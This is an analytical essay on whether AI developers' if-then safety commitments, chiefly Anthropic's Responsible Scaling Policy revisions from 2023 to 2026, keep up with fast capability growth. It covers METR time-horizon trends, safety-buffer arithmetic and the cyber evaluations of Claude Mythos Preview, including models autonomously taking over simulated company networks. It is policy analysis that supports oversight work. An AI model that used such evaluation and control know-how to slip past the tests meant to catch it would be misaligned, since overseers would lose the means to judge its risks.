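# Whether capability-triggered safety commitments can keep pace with rapid AI progress

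## How capability-triggered commitments work and what keeping pace requires

A capability-triggered safety commitment is an AI developer's promise about models it has not yet built. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will hold it back or stop developing it until certain safeguards are in place. People who work on AI policy call these promises if-then commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers these policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and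 the automation of AI research.

A capability-triggered commitment protects people only if the warning comes early enough for the developer to act. That depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, and how long the safeguards take to build.

### One commitment in detail

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, wrote a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. It examines one example at length, a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and even fewer of them want to. A model that gave the expertise to anyone who asked would remove that protection.

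The commitment starts from a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become obligatory. Karnofsky calls this a "tripwire". In his example, a model reaches the threshold when its coaching would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

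The developer then needs a way to test whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can directly test whether it would enable novices to build a biological weapon, since they would have to make and release a real one. A developer can instead have novices work in a laboratory on a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick and cheap. Most tests in 2024 were of the second kind. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be close to it. For this reason, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For example, the model might have to walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as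 making the weapon. Once a model passes that test, there is no practical way to rule the ability out, and the paper argues that the developer should act as if the model has it.

The response in the example allows the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and requires the developer to store the model's weights (its trained parameters) where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. The developer needs both safeguards because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

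If the developer cannot do these things in time, it does not deploy the model, or even keep it in storage, until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before any model reaches the threshold.

Real policies are less complete than the example. According to METR's comparison of the twelve policies, only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had capability thresholds, a stated timing for tests, and conditions for halting both deployment and development.

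### The case for the design and the case against it

Karnofsky argues that people can agree on an if-then commitment even though they disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive and nobody can settle the question. Those who expect a capability soon can expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come can expect the commitment to require little more than running tests. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, makes the same case from his experience as METR's policy director.

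The commitment also gives a company a reason to start work before it needs the result. A developer that can estimate when it will reach a threshold can work out which people and research it must fund now. Painter has seen this happen inside companies. He says leaders tend to regard the security and safety teams as nice to have until the company states a link between capabilities and safeguards. They then notice that those teams could become the bottleneck on the next model, and they hire. Anthropic has said much the same about its own teams.

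Karnofsky's other reason is that a full analysis of each risk could take years, and capabilities might advance quickly in the meantime. He would rather companies start with educated guesses at thresholds and refine them than wait. Some of the preparation would be useful even if the guesses were wrong, since strong security for model weights helps against many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

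The *Sketch* reserves if-then commitments for dangers whose safeguards are costly or need long preparation, because a developer can simply adopt a quick and cheap measure as soon as the danger looks at all plausible. The commitments therefore apply to the slowest safeguards, which makes keeping pace harder. For example, when Karnofsky wrote, getting models to reliably refuse dangerous requests was an unsolved research problem, with no guarantee of a solution on any particular schedule.

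The case against these commitments builds on this. When a test shows that a threshold is near, the developer still has months of work ahead, or research with no known end, while its models keep improving. If they improve fast enough, the developer learns of the danger when it already has a dangerous model on its servers, and delay is the only part of the promise left to rely on. That delay has no fixed length, comes when the model is worth the most money, and could benefit competitors who promised nothing. The company would therefore be under the most pressure to break its promise in the situation the promise was made for.

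Karnofsky concedes much of this in the Carnegie Endowment primer, where he warns against assuming that if-then commitments will be mature enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrive within a few years. He does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thinks regulation will have to follow. He also suggests that early commitments include an escape clause allowing a company to stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building something more capable. He argues that preparing for models that do not exist yet is hard, but perhaps necessary if dangerous abilities could appear quickly and safeguards are slow to build. Voluntary commitments, he says, may for now be the fastest way to learn how to test models and protect them. That seems right, but it supports making the commitments more than relying on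 them. Judging how far anyone can rely on them requires, in part, a measure of how fast AI is progressing.

### Time horizons and doubling times

The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which a group of METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. To find it, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs the model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

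$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted parameters. The 50 percent horizon is the $t$ at which $p(t)$ equals one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

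The doubling time is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. The original paper estimated it at about seven months over 2019 to 2025, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of fourteen models. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months (196 days), but fitting only models since 2023 gave 131 days, a little over four months, and fitting only those since 2024 gave 89 days.

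So a developer can get a doubling time of seven months, about four months or three months, largely by choosing where the trend line starts. The choice of tasks also matters, as the fit since 2024 gave 109 days on the old set. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take a human eight hours or more, METR measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The journalist Timothy Lee (April 2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's error bars for one leading model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the recent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

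*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis doesn't settle which starting year is right for the trend, but METR's interval for the fit since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes a doubling time of seven months. Seven months therefore looks too slow to plan with in 2026, though it is much less clear whether the right figure is four months or three.

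The pace of progress can also change while a developer is relying on it. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own index of test results. Outsiders have limited ability to check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

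### How large the buffer must be

Developers test at set checkpoints, such as a date, an amount of training or a release, rather than continuously. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) observed that the gains of 2025 on hard mathematics and science questions came largely without larger training runs, so a checkpoint tied to the size of a run would have missed many of them.

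Testing takes time too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and laboratory trials with human novices take longer. Building and installing the required safeguards then takes further time, called the lead time. Models keep improving throughout, so a developer has to start preparing before a model reaches the capability threshold. It can do this by setting an alert threshold, a lower test score that triggers the preparation. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. Under its first policy, for instance, Anthropic was to test models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

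The size of the buffer follows from the worst case. Suppose a developer's best model scores just below the alert threshold at one checkpoint, and the next version passes it a day later. Nobody finds out until the next checkpoint, $C$ months on. Testing takes another $T$ months and the safeguards a further $L$. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, it has doubled $(C+T+L)/D$ times before the safeguards are ready. Users may also get more out of a model after its release, for example by giving it better tools; call that gain $G$, again counted in doublings. The buffer $B$, in doublings, must then satisfy

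$$B \geq \frac{C + T + L}{D} + G$$

and the alarm must go off at or below $2^{-B}$ of the capability threshold.

If checkpoints are six months apart, testing takes one month, lead time is three months and there is no capability gain after release, the total is ten months. In this example, the capability threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week.

| Doubling time | Buffer needed | Alarm level, as a share of the threshold | Alarm level for a 40-hour threshold |
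|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.4 doublings | about 1/3 | about 15 hours |
| 4 months | 2.5 doublings | about 1/6 | about 7 hours |
| 89 days | 3.4 doublings | about 1/11 | just under 4 hours |

These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe an actual company, but they show how much the answer depends on the assumed trend. A developer that believes in the seven-month trend can wait to start until its models have a third of the worrying ability. On the 89-day trend, it has to start when they have less than a tenth, and many people inside the company will probably still think the danger is remote.

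The lead time is the number most likely to be wrong, because some of the safeguards need research. If they took a year instead of three months, the buffer at a four-month doubling time would grow from 2.5 to 4.75 doublings, and the alarm would have to go off at about 1/27 of the threshold. More frequent testing shrinks the buffer. With monthly checkpoints and the original three months of lead time, 1.25 doublings would be enough. If better tools double a model's horizon after release, the alarm level has to be halved.

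A developer whose buffer is too small can still keep its commitment by pausing, but only if it knows in time that it needs to. Suppose a company sized its buffer at 1.4 doublings, based on the seven-month trend, but the horizon actually doubles every 89 days. Growth then uses up the buffer in about 127 days. In the worst case, the next checkpoint is six months away, so a model crosses the capability threshold about eight weeks before anyone tests for it. To allow a timely pause, the buffer must cover at least the checkpoint interval and the testing, which comes to 2.4 doublings at the 89-day rate. A company with that much buffer can pause for three months while it builds the safeguards. With less, it may have a dangerous model without knowing it, and a delay can at most keep the model from spreading further.

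### Limits of the calculation

Time horizon is only a proxy for the abilities that worry people. METR's tasks are about software, and none of the curves above measures how well a model can help a novice make a pathogen. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differ widely, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

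Doublings also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model could quickly use up a buffer of 2.5 doublings in the 2-to-30-minute range.

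Other critics doubt that the measure reflects real work well. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google released on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, he put the real horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

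A constant gap of that kind would not matter much for the buffer. If real-world ability were always 1/33 of benchmark ability, both would double at the same rate, and the buffer would be the same number of doublings. Naam's more important argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that also holds for dangerous abilities, developers have more time than the table suggests, but it may not hold for all of them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. An average over such different tasks could easily hide one dangerous ability that is far ahead of the rest.

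The top of the scale is also hard to measure. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure. This is another reason to set alert thresholds low. All three alarm levels in the table are within the range METR can still measure, while the 40-hour threshold is above it.

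### Four ways to fall behind

The inequality assumes smooth growth, but models are released one at a time. If a new model is several doublings better than the last, it can be above the capability threshold even though the last was below the alert threshold, and no schedule of checkpoints between releases would have caught this. Forecasting only partly solves the problem. Cotra made careful predictions for the year in mid-January, but by early March she already thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

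The formula includes gains after release as $G$, but a developer has to guess their size in advance. The checkpoint test measures the model with the tools and methods available at the time. If users later find better ones, the model can cross the threshold after release. The developer can still withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

The formula has no term for the spread of capabilities to other developers. It describes one developer that tests its own models and keeps its word. Karnofsky expects any given capability to become cheaper and easier to produce over time, which would let developers who have made no such promise produce it too. A company could then meet every condition above and still delay the risk only by the months it takes someone else to catch up. Painter reports that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released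 its models, people commonly asked whether a developer reduces risk at all by pausing once comparable systems are widely available.

Harm can also occur before a model is tested. If a company tests only shortly before release, the model may already have spent weeks or months writing code and using tools inside the company, with the safeguards its predecessor needed. Even a large buffer doesn't help during that period, because nobody has yet compared the model with the alert threshold.

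## Anthropic's fixed evaluation intervals, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026, and it keeps a public record of the changes. Over that period it loosened its testing schedule and then dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

| Versions | When Anthropic assesses its models | What it promises if safeguards are not ready |
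|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After every 4x rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | To pause training and deployment |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | After a 4x rise in effective compute, or 6 months of accumulated improvements | To restrict deployment and further scaling |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | In a public report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses of significantly more capable models | To explain why the benefits justify the risks, and to delay in certain competitive situations |

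### Why Anthropic tied its tests to compute

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its own models at ASL-2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but probably couldn't yet cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running.

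Anthropic would test for ASL-3 abilities at every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements that need little extra compute, such as better tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

Anthropic chose the fourfold rule to limit how far a model could overshoot a threshold between tests. Because the interval is set in effective compute, faster training brings the next test forward, whereas a calendar interval would allow more overshoot as progress sped up. In the buffer inequality, the checkpoint interval is therefore fixed at two doublings of effective compute.

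The sixfold safety buffer was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue during the tests. Suppose the alarm is set at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm at one checkpoint and reaches four times that effective compute by the next. It is then at two-thirds of the dangerous level, so its effective compute can grow by a factor of 1.5 during testing before it reaches that level. A training run that has been going for two months at a steady rate would take one more month to grow that much.

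This buffer included no time for building safeguards. Anthropic expected to end up with a model slightly below the dangerous level and then pause until it had finished any safeguards not prepared in advance. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause.

Effective compute was also a rough measure. Anthropic tracked it through general indicators such as how well a model predicts text, and a model's general progress may be a poor guide to how quickly it is learning biology.

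### OpenAI's shorter interval and sudden abilities

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, aimed for tests at every twofold rise in compute. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, compared this policy with Anthropic's and preferred OpenAI's. It cited earlier research that found in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold rise in compute. SaferAI argued that another ability might change the risk over a threefold rise or less, and that Anthropic could then miss it between tests.

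If an ability grows steadily with the logarithm of compute and takes a fivefold increase to develop fully, it is 86 percent developed after a fourfold increase and 43 percent after a twofold one. A developer that found no trace of the ability at one checkpoint would find it almost complete at the next on Anthropic's schedule. OpenAI's schedule would give a warning when the ability was about half developed. The sixfold buffer doesn't help here, because an ability that first appears at one-fifth of the dangerous level of compute can't be detected at one-sixth.

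This is a good argument for the shorter interval, but it rests on one example, in-context learning, which is a basic skill of language models. Helping someone through every step of making a weapon takes many skills, which are unlikely to appear all at once. In 2024 Anthropic thought that capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but its first policy had said that higher safety levels might call for tests at every twofold rise.

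The shorter interval also means twice as many tests, and SaferAI said OpenAI's plan was wiser only if the company could stick to it. SaferAI also recommended that OpenAI copy Anthropic's practice of testing every three months, to account for improvements made after training. Anthropic soon found that it couldn't comfortably keep to that schedule.

### The move to six months

The second version, in October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but extended the calendar interval from three months to six. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the three-month schedule had forced the company's teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

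In a self-review on the policy's updates page, Anthropic (2026) reports that its latest round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Even so, some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic said the longer interval would avoid rushed work of this kind.

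Testing less often in order to test better is reasonable in principle. In three extra months between tests, the time horizon grows by 0.75 of a doubling if it doubles every four months, and by about one doubling if it doubles every 89 days. A test that brings out only half of a model's real horizon underestimates it by one doubling. If the rushed tests were that poor, Anthropic lost nothing by slowing down. But Anthropic also said the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, which makes it harder to argue that better testing would make up for the delay. The change also came in the year when, by METR's later estimates, progress may have started to speed up.

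Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision. It said the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be, and admitted that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish a buffer. From then on, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, using informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round of testing. Some readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, complained that this replaced numbers with the company's judgment. Anthropic defended the change by saying that its most accurate tests changed too often to write into a policy.

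Both sides have a point, but it is worrying that Anthropic stopped saying how big its buffer was when it lengthened the evaluation interval, because a longer interval calls for a bigger buffer.

### The trigger fires in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for its new model Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, but had not established that the model did.

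Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had foreseen a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. This rule makes a late response less likely, because uncertainty is enough to require action.

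The safeguards were ready in time. They included classifiers, which are separate models that scan users' messages and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. They also included stronger security against theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Anthropic (2026) later described the whole upgrade as feasible and its cost to the company as reasonable.

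Anthropic was ready on time because it had started work long before any test required it to, and the testing schedule contributed little. In September 2023 it was already preparing the ASL-3 measures, which it guessed might become necessary within a year or two. In October 2024 it published a planned design with several layers of defence, seven months before it needed them. It had about 20 months to prepare, counting from its first policy. A sixfold buffer could not have provided that much time. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an illustration, and at that rate a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months, even if the warning comes immediately.

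On 14 May, the same month as the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft added little to it. That may well be right, but a deadline is easier to meet when the company can change the requirement, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old standard.

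Anthropic was also unprepared for the next level, ASL-4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, saying that thresholds do not come in neat groups. When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, its policy had a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but Anthropic said only that details of the safeguards for such models would follow.

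### Studies that stronger models overtake

By February 2026 Anthropic described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had therefore supported a large trial in a working laboratory. It said the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

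Anthropic did not name the trial in that account, but a randomized trial of how novices perform in biology illustrates the timing. It ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants, and the results came out in February 2026, about eight months after the start. In eight months, the time horizon of the best models doubles twice if the doubling time is four months, and 2.7 times if it is 89 days. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and then Claude Opus 4.6 by 10 February, so the results were for models at least two releases old.

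The delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a trial finds that a model helps novices a great deal, stronger models almost certainly do too. A finding of little or no help applies only to the models tested. A developer that wants to keep lighter safeguards needs a reassuring result about its newest model, and at the current pace a trial of this length cannot provide one in time.

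The uncertainty did limited damage to Anthropic's own safeguards, because its policy required precautions when in doubt and the company took them. But it undermined Anthropic's hope that when a model reached a threshold, the company could show the evidence to governments and rival companies and persuade them to act as well. A company that says only that it can't rule the danger out has a weak case for asking competitors to take the same precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its threshold for automated AI research was also becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

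### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter safeguards moved to the second category, including security strong enough to stop theft by most states. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those safeguards on its own.

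Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The company that paused also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also cited ambiguous evidence and a political climate that had turned against regulation. It thought that some of the safeguards it had once planned might be impossible for a company to build alone. Its example was the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, which RAND describes as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

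Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. Its safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons are therefore permanent and no longer depend on a timely warning. For later dangers, the company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. It still promises to delay in a few situations that depend on what its competitors do.

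Anthropic still uses a fixed interval, but now for publishing Risk Reports. Every three to six months, it publishes a report that assesses the overall dangers from its models and whether the benefits justify them. Under version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

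A Risk Report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. If the next one comes six months later, the most recent full assessment can be about seven months out of date by then. Separate analyses are meant to fill that gap, but Anthropic alone decides when a model is "significantly" more capable. The fourfold rule was crude, but it required staff to test once a numerical threshold was reached. The 30-day limit starts only once the company reaches its conclusion, and version 3.4 sets no deadline for reaching it.

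In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund wrote that their first reaction was rather negative but that they became more positive on closer reading. Their main worry was that without its explicit pledge to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a report in which Anthropic acknowledges a high risk and justifies going ahead will not cause the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting.

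But Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The first version had let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund thought that keeping the pledge alongside this clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic acknowledged a similar flaw in the old policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred honesty about the constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, though they noted that the company would still largely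 be judging its own work.

Critics on LessWrong called the whole strategy of if-then commitments a failure. One argued that nobody had built tests clear enough to serve as the "if", and that the few companies that had promised anything like a "then" regretted it. In this view, people worried about AI spent years on evaluations and company policies when they should have pressed governments for measures that would take effect immediately, such as liability for harm or limits on new data centres. A defender of the policy replied that governments had been even less willing to slow AI down directly, and that a global pause in 2023 would have come too early to prevent much risk.

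The critics overstate their case, because in May 2025 Anthropic met a condition it had set in advance and had the safeguards ready. Their case is stronger for the higher levels, because Anthropic never fully defined the ASL-4 safeguards and withdrew the commitment before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

### How much of the failure was due to speed

If models had improved half as fast, the laboratory studies would have suffered much less. The time horizon would have doubled once in eight months, instead of twice as it does at the four-month rate, and a reassuring result would have stayed useful for longer. This part of the failure is therefore mostly due to speed. Some ambiguity would have remained, because quick tests measure knowledge and the threshold concerns what people can do with it.

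The three-month schedule would have been just as hard to keep if models had improved more slowly. Its dates were fixed, and the teams fell behind because good tests are slow to design and run. Slower progress would only have made the move to six months less risky. Anthropic also lacked a buffer figure because it didn't know how to calculate one, although slower progress would have given researchers more time to learn.

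No late warning forced Anthropic to give up its pledge to pause. The ASL-3 safeguards were working, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. A perfect test with an instant result would not have removed that fear or produced the government help that the strongest security requires. By Anthropic's own account, then, competition and politics explain most of this change. That account deserves some caution, since a company would rather blame its rivals and the government than its own commercial interests. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but point out that, by this logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

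Faster progress still made the pledge harder to keep, and it also increased the buffer needed to build the safeguards without pausing. The 2023 design needed a sixfold buffer to cover the interval and the tests. At ninefold growth a year, adding three months to build the safeguards raises that to about tenfold, and adding a year raises it to 54-fold. The alarm would then have to go off when a model had less than 2 percent of the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous. Anthropic has not required a numerical buffer since October 2024, so outsiders have no figure to compare with these.

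## Claude Mythos Preview and the size of jumps between model generations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Because the model was so good at hacking, the company gave it only to selected partners, who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. A buffer sized for steady growth fails if a new model is far ahead of the last one, and Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a possible jump of that kind. How big the jump looks depends heavily on the test, and also on whether one compares the model with the best from any company or with Anthropic's own previous model.

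### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a human attacker would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

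AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed one of AISI's two simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the other, Cooling Tower, whose target includes industrial equipment. It succeeded there in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck.

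With only ten attempts per version, the difference between 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones could be due to chance (Fisher exact test, p = 0.37). The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer version was better. AISI concluded that one model can improve greatly between versions, without a new release.

Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model started inside a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

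Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models was also much smaller on short tasks than on long sequences of actions. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, Mythos Preview solved more than 85 percent of AISI's apprentice-level exercises, about as many as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### How far ahead of the trend

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, using tasks such as exploiting a flaw in a web application. It reports the 80 percent horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when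 any single model was left out.

In the earlier example, the interval between tests, the testing and the safeguards take ten months in total. The horizon doubles 1.25 times in that period at the November rate and 2.1 times at the February rate. A buffer that looked sufficient in November would therefore have been too small after the February revision, even without a jump in capability.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, then beat both trends. AISI did not know whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and it could not measure exactly how far above the trends the models were. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without that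 limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The best estimate of the jump's size comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

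Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Several benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and both models were close to the maximum score on many of the older tests. *How good is Mythos?* gives a more cautious reading, in which the evidence from isolated challenges is compatible with models being exactly on trend or several months ahead. The longer tests and the newer, harder benchmarks make it more likely that they are ahead.

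### A smaller step on a general index

Mythos Preview looks less exceptional on broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argued that Mythos Preview was close to this trend.

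Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about rapid AI progress, relied on a graph by Ramez Naam. Epoch's table has no score for Mythos Preview, so Naam used a Claude model to help convert Anthropic's own scores to the public scale. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the graph's score for at least one older model doesn't match the public one.

Epoch AI's table allows a rough check without the graph. It gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, a score of 162.5. If Mythos Preview had been that good in April, it would have been about 3 points above the trend line, or two and a half months ahead. That is still within the range where Epoch would expect the next record to fall with 90 percent probability. Marcus is therefore probably right about general ability, but the check provides little evidence about hacking, the danger that led Anthropic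 to hold the model back.

The jump is larger on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the company's graph by eye as about 153 points for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That is about half a year's normal progress in two months. Anthropic also estimated the growth rate before and after a break in the trend, but the result depends too heavily on where the break is placed to be much use for forecasting. With the break at Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but with the break one model earlier it rose only from 15.5 to 28.8.

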